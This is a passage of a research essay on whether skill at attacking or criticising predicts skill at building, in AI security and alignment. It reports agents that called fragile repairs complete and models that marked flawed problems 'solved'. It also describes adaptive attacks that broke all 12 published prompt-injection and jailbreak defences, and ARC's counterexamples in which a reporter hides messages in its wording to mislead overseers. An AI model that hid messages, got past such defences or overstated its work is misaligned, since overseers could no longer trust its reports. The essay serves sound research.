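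In the semifinal, a system had to prove that a flaw existed before it could get credit for patching it. This disadvantaged systems that were strong at patching but weak at finding flaws, so the organisers dropped the requirement in the final. They also tested each patch in the final against every team's attacks, which is a tougher check than trying only the attack that the patch's author had in mind.

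Seven teams reached the final. Together, their systems found 54 of the flaws that the organisers had planted and patched 43, according to MeriTalk. CyberScoop reports these results as 77 and 61 percent, which implies about 70 planted flaws, but Zhang, Park and colleagues count 63 in the scored challenges. The systems also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. They patched 11 of the 12 in Java programs and none of the six in C programs.

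So the systems found some real flaws in C programs but failed to repair them. This is some evidence that being able to find flaws isn't enough to be able to fix them, though it rests on only six flaws. We also can't tell from totals for seven teams whether the best finders were the best at patching.

The team from Theori, which came third, had won the capture-the-flag finals of the hacking conference DEF CON eight times, as Infosecurity Magazine's *#DEFCON* reports. Its system found the most real flaws in Java programs and spent the least money per patch. These accomplished breakers built something that worked very well, but it was a system for finding and patching flaws, so attacking had given them experience of the task they were automating. It is harder to say whether they could design a secure bank.

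### Newer agents and harder repairs

Agents had improved a great deal by October 2026, when Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026) compared attack and repair again in *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* They gave three agents 209 publicly known memory-safety flaws, which let a program read or write memory that it shouldn't. GPT-5.5 exploited 201 of them and repaired 178. Opus 4.7 exploited 167 and repaired 120. GPT-5.3-Codex exploited the fewest, 161, but repaired 175.

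GPT-5.3-Codex successfully attacked 40 fewer flaws than GPT-5.5 but repaired only three fewer. Opus 4.7 was relatively stronger at attacking. It successfully attacked all 20 flaws in which a program keeps using memory it has already released, but repaired only 11 of them. Opus 4.7 ran in Claude Code and the other two models ran in OpenCode, so some of the difference may again come from the tools.

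Heldt and colleagues also tested seven agents on five programs that had no public solutions. They gave partial credit on a scale from 0 to 1, and a repair had to leave the program working.

| Agent | Attack score | Repair score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 5 | 0.600 | 0.217 |
| OpenCode with GLM-5.3 | 0.593 | 0.315 |
| OpenCode with Qwen3.8 Max | 0.533 | 0.000 |
| OpenCode with Kimi K3 | 0.519 | 0.130 |
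| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.133 | 0.233 |
| Codex with Daybreak Blue | 0.133 | 0.200 |
| OpenCode with Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.044 | 0.217 |

The correlation between the two columns is about −0.19, so the better attackers in this group were, if anything, slightly worse at repair. Qwen3.8 Max scored above one half at attacking and zero at repairing. Comparing only agents that ran in the same software improved the correlation for the five custom agents in BountyBench, but not here, where Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8 Max both ran in OpenCode and had opposite strengths.

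We should be careful with these figures too. Heldt and colleagues chose the five programs because they knew them well, and they warn that an attack score and a repair score measure different things even when both concern the same flaw. The direction of the difference between the scores also varied by program, with the agents doing better at repairing than at attacking on two of the five.

The repairs were often fragile. Another attack still worked in 92 (about 18 percent) of the 524 testing intervals in which a defender had stopped the original attack. Many of these intervals involved unfinished repairs, and they came from continuing sessions rather than separate trials. In another part of the study, an attacker that could read the defender's changes won 115 of 117 rounds. That figure overstates how often its attacks succeeded, because the attacker also won whenever the repair itself broke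 the program.

The agents were not good at telling when they had finished, either. Heldt and colleagues had scores for 12 repairs that agents working on the five programs claimed were complete, and nine of them received less than full credit. They also gave one agent structured instructions for reviewing its own patch, instead of a general request to review it. This made no difference to the score in eight of nine comparisons and raised it a lot in the ninth.

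An agent that is good at attacking other people's programs may still miss the flaw in its own repair. This may be because it has the same blind spots in both roles, or because it stops looking for flaws once the original attack fails. Better instructions or a larger budget might fix the second problem.

### Why a patch is less than a design

BountyBench gives an example of how little a patch can require. Users of a system called Lunary could delete other organisations' projects because the program never checked who owned a project. An agent fixed this by adding one condition to one line of code.

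In the notation used earlier, someone who patches a known flaw starts with a design *d* and an attack *a*₁ for which *F(d, a*₁*)* is true. They look for a changed design *d′* that does the same job and satisfies

¬*F(d′, a*₁*)*

The builder of a secure system has to satisfy ∀*a* ¬*F(d, a)*, and nobody supplies the attack or the first version of the design.

The tests reflect this difference. BountyBench accepts a patch if the original attack stops working and the program passes other checks. Zhang, Ji and colleagues acknowledge that a patch can pass without fully removing the flaw, or while damaging a part of the program that the checks don't cover. A 90 percent repair rate on such a test is therefore an upper estimate of how often the agent solved the problem.

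*CWE-bench* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues, 2026) gives agents a real program and a description of who might attack it, but no hint about what the flaws are, where they are, or how many there are. The paper compares this with securing a file-sharing server. If the server builds file names carelessly from what users type, an attacker can read private files through any one place where it does so. A defender has to find every such place, and cannot solve the problem by switching off downloads.

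Claude Opus 5.5 did best, fixing 67.1 percent of the 250 programs on a single attempt and 79.2 percent at least once in four attempts. GPT-6 Astra was close behind on a single attempt, at 64.2 percent. The four-attempt figure is useful only to someone who can tell which attempt succeeded, and a real defender would not have the test's hidden attacks to check with.

The agents also failed on different programs. Claude Opus 5.5 fixed 198 of the 250 at least once, but it and the next two agents together fixed 226. A team that used several agents would therefore miss fewer flaws than a team that ran the best one repeatedly. Using several agents would not help with the 20 programs that all eleven agents in the study failed to fix.

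Every task still begins with a program whose design and language people have already chosen, and whose flaws the researchers inserted. The agent never has to decide what the program should do, which parts to keep apart, or which components to trust, and those decisions had a lot to do with which programs held up in Parker and colleagues' contests. Also, Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues did not score the agents on attacking, so their results can't be used to compare the two skills.

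*To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) argues that defenders need AI agents with offensive skills, partly because existing defensive work is poor at predicting how attacks will happen. This is a good argument for having breakers on the defender's side, where their discoveries can guide repairs. But an agent could do that job well and still be a poor builder, so the argument doesn't assume that learning to break makes an agent better at building, and it isn't evidence that it does.

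### Defences for machine-learning models

Researchers who protect machine-learning models have to design something new more often than people who patch software, and their designs have a poor record. One early problem was the adversarial example, an image with small changes that cause a model to misidentify it. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. They found that seven relied on an effect that made the usual automatic attacks fail without making the model much safer, and showed that attackers could get around it.

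The same thing happened with language models. A jailbreak is a user's prompt that gets a model to do something its developer has forbidden. A prompt injection is text from a third party, perhaps on a web page, that gets a model to act against its user's interests. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks or prompt injections. Most of the original papers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded. Nasr and colleagues got past all 12 defences, most of them with a success rate above 90 percent.

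Two of the defences, Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, are meant to keep a model focused on what its user asked for. They let through as little as 1 percent of a fixed list of old attacks, but more than 95 percent of attacks that adapted to the defence. An online contest to break the defences drew over 500 participants, who found 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting and 178 on Prompt Sandwiching.

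A third defence, RPO, resembles the product of a repair loop. Its designers collected attacks and had a computer search for an instruction to the model that would block them. Nasr and colleagues then attacked it with two methods of their own, which succeeded 98 and 96 percent of the time. RPO had blocked the attacks its designers collected but left the model open to others, much as the breaker that lacked A5 let design D4 through.

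Nasr and colleagues picked the 12 defences to cover a range of techniques, so we can't infer from the results what share of all published defences would fail. They also used a lot of computing power, so a defence they defeated might still stop a casual attacker. But the gap between attack success rates of near zero and 90 percent is too large for these details to explain. The designers had mostly tested their defences against old or general-purpose attacks, which fits Schneier's law that anyone can design a system they can't break themselves.

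Better attackers would probably have published fewer bad defences, since they would have broken some of their own designs first, but they might not have had better ones to publish instead. Andy Zou, for example, knew at least as much about attacking language models as most of the people who defend them. He was lead author on both GCG, a standard automatic attack on these models, and Circuit Breakers, one of the 12 defences that were broken.

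Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr, who worked on the attacks against the 12 defences, also helped create CaMeL, a different kind of design presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025). CaMeL divides the work between two language models and ordinary software, rather than trying to make a model recognise malicious text. One model receives only the user's request and writes a plan. The other reads the untrusted text but cannot act. The software runs the plan and checks where each piece of information came from before allowing an action such as sending an email.

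People who have broken many defences that rely on a model's judgement have good reason to prefer one that doesn't, so their experience may well have shaped CaMeL's design. The design resembles the cash-machine team's decision to send everything through OpenSSL, because both rely on a part of the system that people understand better. However, an agent with CaMeL completes fewer tasks than one without it. CaMeL also protects only the agent's actions, so a malicious web page can still mislead the model into writing a false summary of that page.

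## Language models: measured ability to criticise and to solve

A language model can both solve a problem and criticise solutions to it, and researchers can train a copy of the model in one role to see whether it gets better at the other. They can't run that experiment on a career like Knudsen's or Carlini's. Most of the studies use programming contests or mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. These problems are much smaller than an alignment proposal, but writing a contest program is a small version of the builder's task, because the program must give the right output for every input the rules allow.

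### Solving a problem and breaking a wrong solution

Sinha and colleagues made a test called REFUTE from the 324 wrong programs that remained after they discarded those that random tests had exposed and those with planted errors. A model reads a problem and a wrong program for it, then writes code that prints an input on which the program should fail. A computer confirms that the problem's rules allow this input, runs the wrong program and a correct one on it, and compares the outputs.

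| Model | Problems it should solve | Wrong programs it broke | Broke when also shown a correct program |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini (high) | 48.7% | 8.6% | 9.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 44.0% | 5.8% | 4.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 10.8% | 2.4% | 3.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6.6% | 4.6% | 2.2% |

OpenAI's o3-mini reached 8.9 percent after seeing three worked examples, and did no better when it could run code and see the results. Showing it a correct program hardly helped either. It still usually couldn't find an input on which the correct and incorrect programs differed, so not knowing the right answer can't have been its main difficulty.

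The gap between 48.7 and 9 percent is less solid than it looks, because the models never attempted to solve these problems in the study. Sinha and colleagues took each model's reported rating from programming contests and applied the usual formula, in which a model rated *r* solves a problem rated *p* with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((*p* − *r*)/400))

With its rating of 2,130, o3-mini should solve half of the problems rated 2,130 and one in eleven of those rated 2,530. The 48.7 percent is the average of these forecasts across all the problems in the test.

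The choice of programs also widened the gap. Sinha and colleagues dropped the easiest problems, which affects both columns, but their preference for well-hidden errors lowers only the breaking rates. Half of the programs had passed at least 17 tests before failing one. We can partly correct for this by putting back the 58 programs that random tests exposed and assuming that o3-mini would have broken every one, which raises its rate to about 23 percent. We can't easily correct for the earlier choice of which wrong programs to collect, and a model would probably break an ordinary beginner's program much more often.

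Even at face value, the result shows only that a model can score high at solving without scoring high at breaking. Our question is the reverse, whether skill at breaking is enough for solving. To test that, we would need a model that breaks most of the programs, and none of these comes close.

The pattern of successes is more informative than the gap. Models are less likely to solve harder problems, but Sinha and colleagues found no clear relation between a problem's difficulty and the two best models' chance of breaking a wrong program for it. They also found no clear effect of the number of tests the program had passed or its author's skill. With so few successes, the study could have missed a weak trend. Still, if models broke programs mainly by solving the problem first and comparing their solution with the program, difficulty should have mattered a lot.

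Some methods of breaking also involve building. People who hunt for errors in contest programs often write a slow but simple solution, then run both programs on random inputs until their outputs differ. The models rarely did this unless told to. When they did, about 35 percent of their attempts ended in a false counterexample, mostly because the simple solution was wrong. When Sinha and colleagues supplied a correct program to compare against, DeepSeek-V3's success rate rose from 4.0 to 15.1 percent. DeepSeek-R1, which should solve four times as many of the problems as V3, reached only 9.9 percent with the same help.

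All these models date from early 2025 or before. An AI model produced the attack on HAWK eighteen months later, so a 9 percent success rate can't be used to judge what current systems can break.

### Scores that rise together

In the autumn of 2026, Yang and Wang ran a related test on fourteen newer models, using 30 pairs of mechanics problems (*Language Models Can Notice an Impossible Engineering Problem*, 2026). One problem in each pair is valid, and the other is the same except for one changed value or assumption that makes it physically impossible. In one pair, a beam rests on a bed that can push it up but can't hold it down, and the loads must lift its left end by 3.49 millimetres. A gauge reading in the valid version agrees with this, but in the impossible version the gauge shows that end moving down by 2.84 millimetres.

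The models had to answer each problem and mark it "solved" or "cannot solve", and nobody warned them that some problems were flawed. Rejecting an impossible problem is easier than finding a counterexample to someone's design, but the model still has to look for a flaw in what it was given. Yang and Wang measured solving on another 25 problems, all valid.

GPT-6 Astra solved all 25 problems and rejected all 30 impossible ones. Across the 14 models, the rankings by problems solved and by impossible problems rejected had a correlation of 0.70, which is fairly strong but allows large exceptions. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 solved more problems than GPT-5.5 (19 compared with 16) but rejected far fewer impossible ones (seven compared with 28).

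Counting rejections also understates how often some models noticed the flaw in a problem. Claude Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5 together failed to reject 12 of 90 impossible problems. According to AI raters and a check of the numbers, 11 of those 12 replies stated the flaw, solved a corrected version, and then marked the original "solved". In one problem, a gauge reading contradicted the lifting of a beam. Fable 5.1 noted the contradiction, set the reading aside, and gave the right answer for a beam that lifts. Sonnet 5 mistakenly took the reading as confirmation that the end of the beam had stayed down.

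The results for the open model gpt-oss-120b show why a rejection score should be reported with a false-alarm rate. The model rejected 10 impossible problems but also 14 of the 25 valid ones, each time giving as its only reason that the calculation was too hard to do by hand. It solved none of the valid problems.

An older comparison, *RealCritic* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025), found almost no relation between the two skills. Six models answered questions in mathematics and science, then criticised and corrected a set of existing solutions. A critique counted as good if the corrected answer was right. Half of the solutions from other models were already right, so a critic that changed nothing would score about 50 percent.

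| Model | Solving alone | After criticising its own solutions | After criticising other models' solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B-Math | 67.6% | 62.5% | 58.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 64.0% | 61.0% | 57.2% |
| o1-mini | 59.3% | 62.6% | 65.6% |
| Mistral Large | 58.9% | 57.1% | 61.0% |
| GPT-4o | 58.6% | 54.1% | 55.1% |
| LLaMA 3.1 70B | 56.0% | 51.7% | 55.8% |

The correlation between solving alone and criticising others' work is about 0.03. It is this low largely because of o1-mini, the best critic, whose solving scores look suspicious. It answered 20 percent of the college mathematics questions correctly on its own and 44 percent after reviewing its answers, a larger jump than one would expect if it had been unable to solve the questions it first missed. Without o1-mini the correlation is about 0.31. Neither figure is reliable with so few models, and the last column mixes finding an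 error with fixing it.

Five of the six models did worse after reviewing their own solutions. On most of the tests they gained less than 5 percentage points by correcting wrong answers, and they often lost more than 10 by flagging right answers as wrong and changing them.

Tang and colleagues scored corrections because an easier way of scoring critics had misled people. An earlier test, CriticBench, checked only whether the critic's verdict on a solution was right. When people read the critiques, they found that 26 percent of all critiques were poor even though the verdict was correct. A breaker score based on verdicts would give these full credit, although they contain no valid counterexample.

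In a large enough group of models, skill at criticising and skill at solving should rise together, because a model that does well on one standard test usually does well on others. *Observational Scaling Laws* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) found that a single dimension accounted for about 80 percent of the variation in language models' scores on a range of these tests. This is not very surprising, since bigger models with more and better training data tend to improve at almost everything.

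Suppose that a model's breaking score *B* and building score *S* both depend on its general ability *G*:

*B* = *aG* + *U*

*S* = *bG* + *V*

*U* is whatever helps only with breaking, and *V* is whatever helps only with building. They are unrelated to each other and to *G*. If we scale *B*, *S* and *G* to a standard deviation of 1, the correlation between *B* and *S* is *a* × *b*. With *a* and *b* both at 0.84, the correlation is about 0.7, close to what Yang and Wang observed, even though neither skill affects the other.

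Under these assumptions, a breaker score is still a useful predictor. A model two standard deviations above average at breaking would, on average, be 1.4 standard deviations above average at building. But if a developer then trains that model on breaking alone and raises only *U*, its breaker score will rise without any change in its builder score, and predictions based on the old correlation will overestimate its skill at building.

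Whether training on criticism really raises only *U* is something an experiment can test.

### What training on criticism changes

Fine-tuning usually trains a model to reproduce good answers. In *Critique Fine-Tuning*, Wang, Yue and Chen (2025) instead showed models a question with an answer that might be wrong, and trained them to reproduce GPT-4o's critique of that answer. When these models then had to solve new problems on six mathematics tests, they scored 4 to 10 percentage points higher than models trained to imitate answers.

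Some of the comparison models had learned to imitate answers that GPT-4o had written, so access to a better teacher doesn't explain the whole gain. This is good evidence that training a model on criticism can make it better at solving problems, at least in mathematics. It is less clear what the models learned from the critiques, because a good critique of a mathematical solution usually explains what the right step would have been. The training material therefore contained correct reasoning as well as practice in spotting errors. Separating their effects would require another group of models that learned only to locate errors, without seeing corrections.

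In *Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), Tang, Li and colleagues went on to train their own critic. They had Qwen2.5-72B criticise a large collection of solutions while looking at a correct solution to the same problem. Without a correct solution to refer to, the model tended to approve wrong answers. They kept only the critiques that led to a valid correction, then trained the model to produce such critiques without seeing the correct solution.

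| What the model criticised and corrected | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong solutions | 39.7% | 50.0% |
| Half right, half wrong | 57.7% | 62.1% |
| The untrained model's own solutions | 61.7% | 62.9% |

The percentages are the share of answers that were right after correction. The ten-point gain on wrong solutions shows that training made the model better at turning a failed attempt into a right answer. But all the scores come from revising an existing solution, which gives the model more to work with than solving a problem from scratch.

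The last row is the closest to using a critic to improve one's own work, and its gain was only 1.2 points. In RealCritic, the same untrained model scored 64.0 percent on the same eight sets of questions when it did not revise its answers. The comparison is rough because the two studies' figures for the untrained critic differ by almost a point, but it suggests that the training mostly reduced the harm self-criticism had been doing.

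The source of the errors also mattered. In one version, the model was trained on errors that a model had inserted into correct solutions, mostly simple arithmetic slips and confused variables. With the most training data, its average over the three kinds of solution fell to 49.0 percent, below the untrained model's 53.0. A model trained to criticise alignment proposals using planted flaws could have the same problem if those flaws are simpler than real ones.

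Training the model to criticise only mathematics solutions improved its criticism of science solutions, raising its score from 52.8 to 61.4 percent, again when half of the solutions were wrong.

A better critic can also help a builder without becoming one. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *DeepCritic*, trained Qwen2.5-7B to examine a mathematical solution step by step and name the first wrong step. They scored it with

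*F* = 2*xy* / (*x* + *y*)

where *x* is the share of wrong solutions in which the critic finds the first error and *y* is the share of correct solutions that it accepts. A critic that calls everything wrong has *y* = 0 and so scores zero. The untrained model scored 34.1 on a scale of 0 to 100. After learning from about 4,500 detailed critiques it scored 54.1, and further training with rewards for correct judgements raised this to 67.1.

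Yang and colleagues then used the trained critic as the breaker in a short repair loop. The much larger Qwen2.5-72B solved 77 percent of 500 mathematics problems on its own, and 82 percent when it could revise its solutions using the trained critic's objections. The revisions turned 7 percent of the solutions from wrong to right and 2 percent from right to wrong. With the untrained critic, the score fell slightly to 76.2 percent. The builder was the same model in each case and received no further training, so the result shows that a good breaker helps in the loop, but the experiment did not test whether that breaker could do the builder's job.

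Critiques that people or models judge to be good don't always lead to better revisions. Yu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement*, trained the same critics in two ways. In the first, a judge model compared pairs of critiques, and the critic learned to write the kind the judge preferred. In the second, a separate model revised its response after reading each critique, the judge compared the revision with the original, and the critic learned to write critiques that led to preferred revisions.

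On new tasks, the judge preferred the untrained LLaMA-2-7B critic's revisions 70.8 percent of the time, counting a tie as half. Training the critic on preferred critiques raised this to 72.3 percent, and training it on the results of the revisions raised it to 81.1 percent. For LLaMA-3-8B, training on preferred critiques lowered the rate from 75.8 to 72.9 percent, while training on revision results raised it to 84.3 percent. Two other critics gained more from training on preferred critiques, about 5 and 10 points, but all five did better when trained on revision results. These figures measure the preferences of the judge, a language model, which can prefer a revision that is no more correct.

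Yu and colleagues' result matters for measuring skill at breaking proposals, because a reader can find no fault with a critique that still gives the builder little to work with. For example, "Your labels are wrong in the hard cases" is a sound objection to the SmartVault proposal, but the description of the human simulator is far more useful to someone looking for a new method.

Training may also carry over in the other direction, from solving to criticism. DeepSeek trained its R1-Distill models to reason at length, using the outputs of a stronger model. In the DeepCritic tests of criticism, the Qwen-based version scored 63.4, compared with 34.1 for Qwen2.5-7B before it was trained as a critic. The LLaMA-based version scored 60.5, compared with 21.0 for LLaMA 3.1 8B. Yang and colleagues conclude that reasoning skill from other tasks transferred to criticism.

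They are probably right, though they compared models that other people had released, which may differ in other ways besides their training in reasoning. In the same table, Qwen's mathematics models scored lower as critics than its general models (20.0 against 34.1 for the small size and 47.9 against 54.6 for the large one), although the large mathematics model was a better solver than the large general model in RealCritic. Training on long reasoning, which includes checking and reconsidering steps, may help criticism in a way that practice at reaching answers does not.

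The R1-Distill model based on Qwen also mixed criticising with solving. Yang and colleagues told it to stop at the first error, but it often continued to the end and wrote out the right answer. A builder improved more with this feedback than with DeepCritic's, partly because the feedback often included the answer.

### Turning a flaw into a better design

In the mathematics tests, a builder told of an error can usually correct the step and carry on, but research often needs a larger change. *Early Discoveries of Algorithm II* (Kulkarni, 2026) describes Algorithmist, a system of AI agents that designs algorithms and writes proofs that they work. Some agents propose designs and others review them for gaps in the proofs, errors in the code, and awkward special cases. Most of its results took about ten rounds of review and revision.

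Algorithmist was good at finding flaws. One of its tasks was to improve a method for publishing words and phrases from people's private texts without revealing much about any one person. A 2020 paper co-authored by Kulkarni had claimed to prove that two versions of the method protect privacy. For one version, Algorithmist found a counterexample with only three items, in which adding a single user changed the weighted counts by more than the proof allowed. It also located the mistake in the proof, which the paper's authors have acknowledged.

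The system also built a new version of a method for extracting phrases. The original method decides which phrases are common enough to publish by comparing a noisy count with a threshold. The system showed by counterexample that one possible improvement, lowering the threshold for phrases that really occur in the data, leaks private information. Its own version sets the threshold using only shorter phrases that have already been published, so the choice of threshold reveals nothing new. This rules out a whole class of leaks, the same kind of repair that worked for Euler's formula. The new method beat the old one by 5 to 84 percent on four datasets, although on one of them the share of spurious phrases rose from 0.6 to 8.7 percent.

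Kulkarni nevertheless found the system weak at producing new ideas. Its best results adapted known techniques, and even after reviewers had exposed a flaw, it "often preferred local repair over a more original change in direction". This happened even though one agent's only job was to suggest surprising ways to reframe the problem. Kulkarni had included that agent because he thought language models were much better at polishing an idea than at producing one that changes the direction of a search.

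This is one researcher's impression, in March 2026, of a system he built, and he doesn't say how often it happened. A local repair is often the right choice, as it was for the Picnic signature scheme. But a builder has to know when a flaw lies in the central idea, as Christiano had to judge with iterated amplification. If Kulkarni's impression is correct, better reviewers would have given his agents more flaws to patch without making them more likely to start again. That would also matter for automated alignment researchers, since nobody expects the first few approaches to be sound.

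Asking one model to solve and criticise at once can have drawbacks. Yang and Wang retested four Claude models on their mechanics problems, changing the reply options from "solved" or "cannot solve" to "solved" or "flawed". The new reply form also asked for the type of defect and a reason. In the table, each arrow points from the result with the original form to the result with the new one.

| Model | Impossible problems rejected | Valid problems solved | Pairs with both right |
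|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 (30 pairs) | 12 → 30 | 28 → 30 | 12 → 30 |
| Opus 4.8 (30 pairs) | 9 → 30 | 24 → 19 | 8 → 19 |
| Sonnet 5.5 (30 pairs) | 27 → 30 | 29 → 25 | 26 → 25 |
| Sonnet 5 (16 pairs) | 0 → 15 | 11 → 7 | 0 → 7 |

Rejections rose in all four models, and the rise was far too large to be due to chance in all but Sonnet 5.5, which had little room to improve. But three of the four solved fewer of the valid problems. Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 each wrongly rejected two valid problems under the new form, and Sonnet 5.5 rejected none, so most of the losses must have had another cause.

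The drops in solving are small, between four and five problems per model, and the models' behaviour varied a lot between runs. Under the original form, Opus 5 rejected 23, 26 and 29 impossible problems in three earlier runs but only 12 in this one. Yang and Wang can't tell whether the company changed the model in the meantime or whether its behaviour simply varies that much. They also changed the wording and the request for a reason together, so it isn't clear which change affected solving.

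The result shows that one request can bring out more of a model's ability to find flaws and, in some models, less of its ability to solve. It doesn't show that learning to criticise makes a model worse at solving, because nobody trained the models between the two forms. The exchange was clearly worthwhile for three of the four models, because they had been failing to reject so many impossible problems. Sonnet 5.5 already rejected nearly all of them, and it got one fewer pair right under the new form. To get both skills from a model like that, someone could let it solve the problem first and have a separate checker decide whether to accept the answer, which is one of the remedies Yang and Wang propose.

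## What alignment research itself shows so far

People have built and attacked alignment proposals in large numbers at least once. In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center held a contest for solutions to the SmartVault problem, which it calls eliciting latent knowledge. It received 197 proposals, awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000, and gave another 24 proposals honourable mentions worth $1,000 each.

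Under ARC's rules, a proposal qualified for a prize if it handled every counterexample published so far, so winning did not mean that the proposal worked. ARC also offered $50,000 for an unfamiliar idea that was promising enough or that took a new idea to break, but no prize exceeded $20,000.

### What happened to the 197 proposals

Most proposals tried to make training prefer the direct translator, which reports what the predictor knows, over the human simulator, which reports what a person watching the footage would believe. ARC sorted about 90 percent of the entries into families and gave counterexamples to each. These are six of the families:

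| What the builder asks for | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| Answers that vary with the predictor's internal state, even when the footage looks the same | The reporter uses the state as a random number, to pick one of the worlds a person would think possible |
| A reporter that nobody can adapt to predict what people believe | The reporter is a human simulator with its workings scrambled |
| Answers that help another AI, for example to work out the predictor's state | The reporter hides messages in its phrasing, or in answers about things nobody can see |
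| Similar answers for similar internal states | The predictor stores sentences, so adding "not" barely changes the state but reverses its meaning |
| Answers that use as little of the predictor's state as possible | Working out what a person will believe sometimes takes less of the state than working out the truth |
| Small changes to the reporter as the predictor gradually improves | The predictor adopts a new way of predicting, for which a human simulator is simpler than an honest translation |

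Several of ARC's replies reuse one argument. ARC assumes that the human simulator is much simpler and faster than the direct translator. If so, a simulator that is scrambled, adds randomness, or copes with missing footage is also simpler and faster than the translator. The breaker relied mostly on this one good idea, as in ARC's original game.

Other proposals were harder to break. When a proposal rewarded answers that help another AI, the reporter could cheat by hiding messages in its choice of words. ARC thought this trick was almost always available and gave such proposals only an honourable mention. Some entrants blocked it by stripping out the wording and requiring the answers to be consistent with one another. To break these proposals, ARC had to imagine a world with enough loose details to carry a message anyway, such as events on the dark side of the moon. It called this a substantial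 extra assumption and gave those proposals prizes.

ARC was less sure of its reply to another family of proposals, which compress the predictor's state until it can still be used to answer questions but no longer shows what a person would believe. The compressor might do this by simulating a person, but ARC did not know whether that was computationally feasible. These proposals failed under the worst-case rule, like all the others, but they did make cheating harder, which would matter to someone who had to choose a method.

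ARC accepted none of the entries as a solution, but it left the status of one unclear. The entrant wanted to train a model that takes a question *Q* and an answer *A* and generates the predictor's internal state *z*. To answer a new question, one would then choose the answer with the highest probability according to

*P(A | Q, z)* ∝ *P(A | Q)* × *P(z | Q, A)*

where ∝ means "is proportional to". The hope was that training would find it easiest to go straight from the word "diamond" to the predictor's representation of a diamond. Considering all the situations that a person might mistake for a diamond would take extra computation.

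ARC had grouped this proposal with the ones that hidden messages defeat, and the entrant objected in the comments. Christiano replied that he might have misunderstood it, and later agreed that it looked more promising than the others in that group. He sketched a different counterexample, in which the model generates signs of tampering first and then stops assuming that the person's answer was right. He thought this counterexample would probably work, but said it was "not yet a formal description". So even the game's inventors could raise an objection that did not fit the proposal, and they noticed because the entrant argued back.

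In the same comments, Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) called the problem unsolved and put the chance of a full worst-case solution at about one in three. ARC later described a different open problem as central to its approach: how to formalise the presumption that quantities are independent unless there is reason to think otherwise.

ARC's researchers were very good at breaking these proposals but had no sound one of their own. This suggests that skill at breaking is not sufficient for building, but the evidence is weak because the problem may have no solution that works in every possible case. Entrants could also earn money for new counterexamples, and several submissions contained some. The contest still can't show whether the two skills are correlated, because ARC did not publish separate scores for breaking and building.

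### Breaking proposals to clarify the problem

Demski's main argument in *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* is that attacking proposals may show researchers what they do not yet understand, even if every proposal fails. When people play the builder/breaker game on the whole alignment problem, words like "agent", "values" and "optimization" keep coming up, and confusion about their meanings hinders progress. Demski suggests playing until one has a vague but plausible plan in plain English, then listing the terms that need better definitions before anyone can judge the plan.

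He sees the game as cooperative, since both players want a plan that avoids catastrophe. A breaker who could find a counterexample showing that the whole plan is hopeless should therefore raise it first, so an objection to a small technical detail can be good news for the builder.

A breaker's objection means that a plan could fail, but outsiders can easily mistake it for a prediction that it will. For example, alignment researchers often warn that an AI trained by reward might seize control of the reward signal, which they call wireheading. Demski explains that the breaker means only that the rewards cannot rule this out, because an AI that wants the reward signal and an AI that wants what its trainers intended can behave identically in training. The breaker would also object to a plan that relied on wireheading, because the AI might not do it.

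In the probabilistic version of the game, the players also have to consider how likely each case is. Demski's example is a plan that works if at least one of several coins lands heads. With ten coins, the chance that they all land tails is 1 in 1,024, which may be too high if failure means catastrophe. With billions of coins, the breaker's objection that they could all land tails no longer matters.

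An unlikely counterexample can still be serious if it suggests many others like it. Fifty independent counterexamples with a 1 percent chance each would give about a 40 percent chance that at least one happens. The builder can protect a plan by having several arguments for its safety. For example, if three arguments each rely on a different pair of three assumptions, one argument still holds if any one assumption is false. But Demski warns that people can make a plan look safer than it is by counting weak arguments.

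The commenter who worried that the game confines researchers to a narrow, contorted part of the problem wanted more experiments. Demski replied that if an experiment can test an assumption, the builder can run it as the next move. The commenter then conceded that the complaint was about how people usually play the game, not the game itself.

However, Demski doubts that results from such experiments on today's models will reliably hold for far more capable ones, while the commenter expects the results to narrow the uncertainty a good deal. This disagreement matters more than the one about the game, because it determines whether a builder can ever answer a breaker's objections with data.

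The contest slightly supports the commenter's worry. ARC was surprised by how similar the entries were, and most explored approaches it had already considered. Having to get past the same counterexamples may have pushed entrants towards the same ideas, although there may also have been few natural ideas to find.

If Demski is right, practice at breaking proposals improves one part of building them, which is stating clearly what a solution has to do. He describes his essay as a grab-bag of thoughts, and it doesn't measure whether people who play the game later write better proposals.

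### AI agents that build

AI systems have a better record as builders when a benchmark defines success. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes the Anthropic study mentioned at the start. AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on ten failures, such as deception, giving in to jailbreaks, and sycophancy (here, agreeing with a user's false belief).

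For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read a shared survey of earlier research, proposed training methods, and tried them on a small open model for about 30 minutes at a time. They posted their results to a forum so that they could build on one another's work. Three to five benchmarks then measured how much of the failure remained, using

closed fraction = (*score* − *baseline*) / (1 − *baseline*)

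where *baseline* is the model's score before training and 1 is a perfect score. If a model improves from 0.4 to 0.7, the method has closed half of the gap. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these fractions, which counts as zero if any benchmark fails to improve. Chen and colleagues also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

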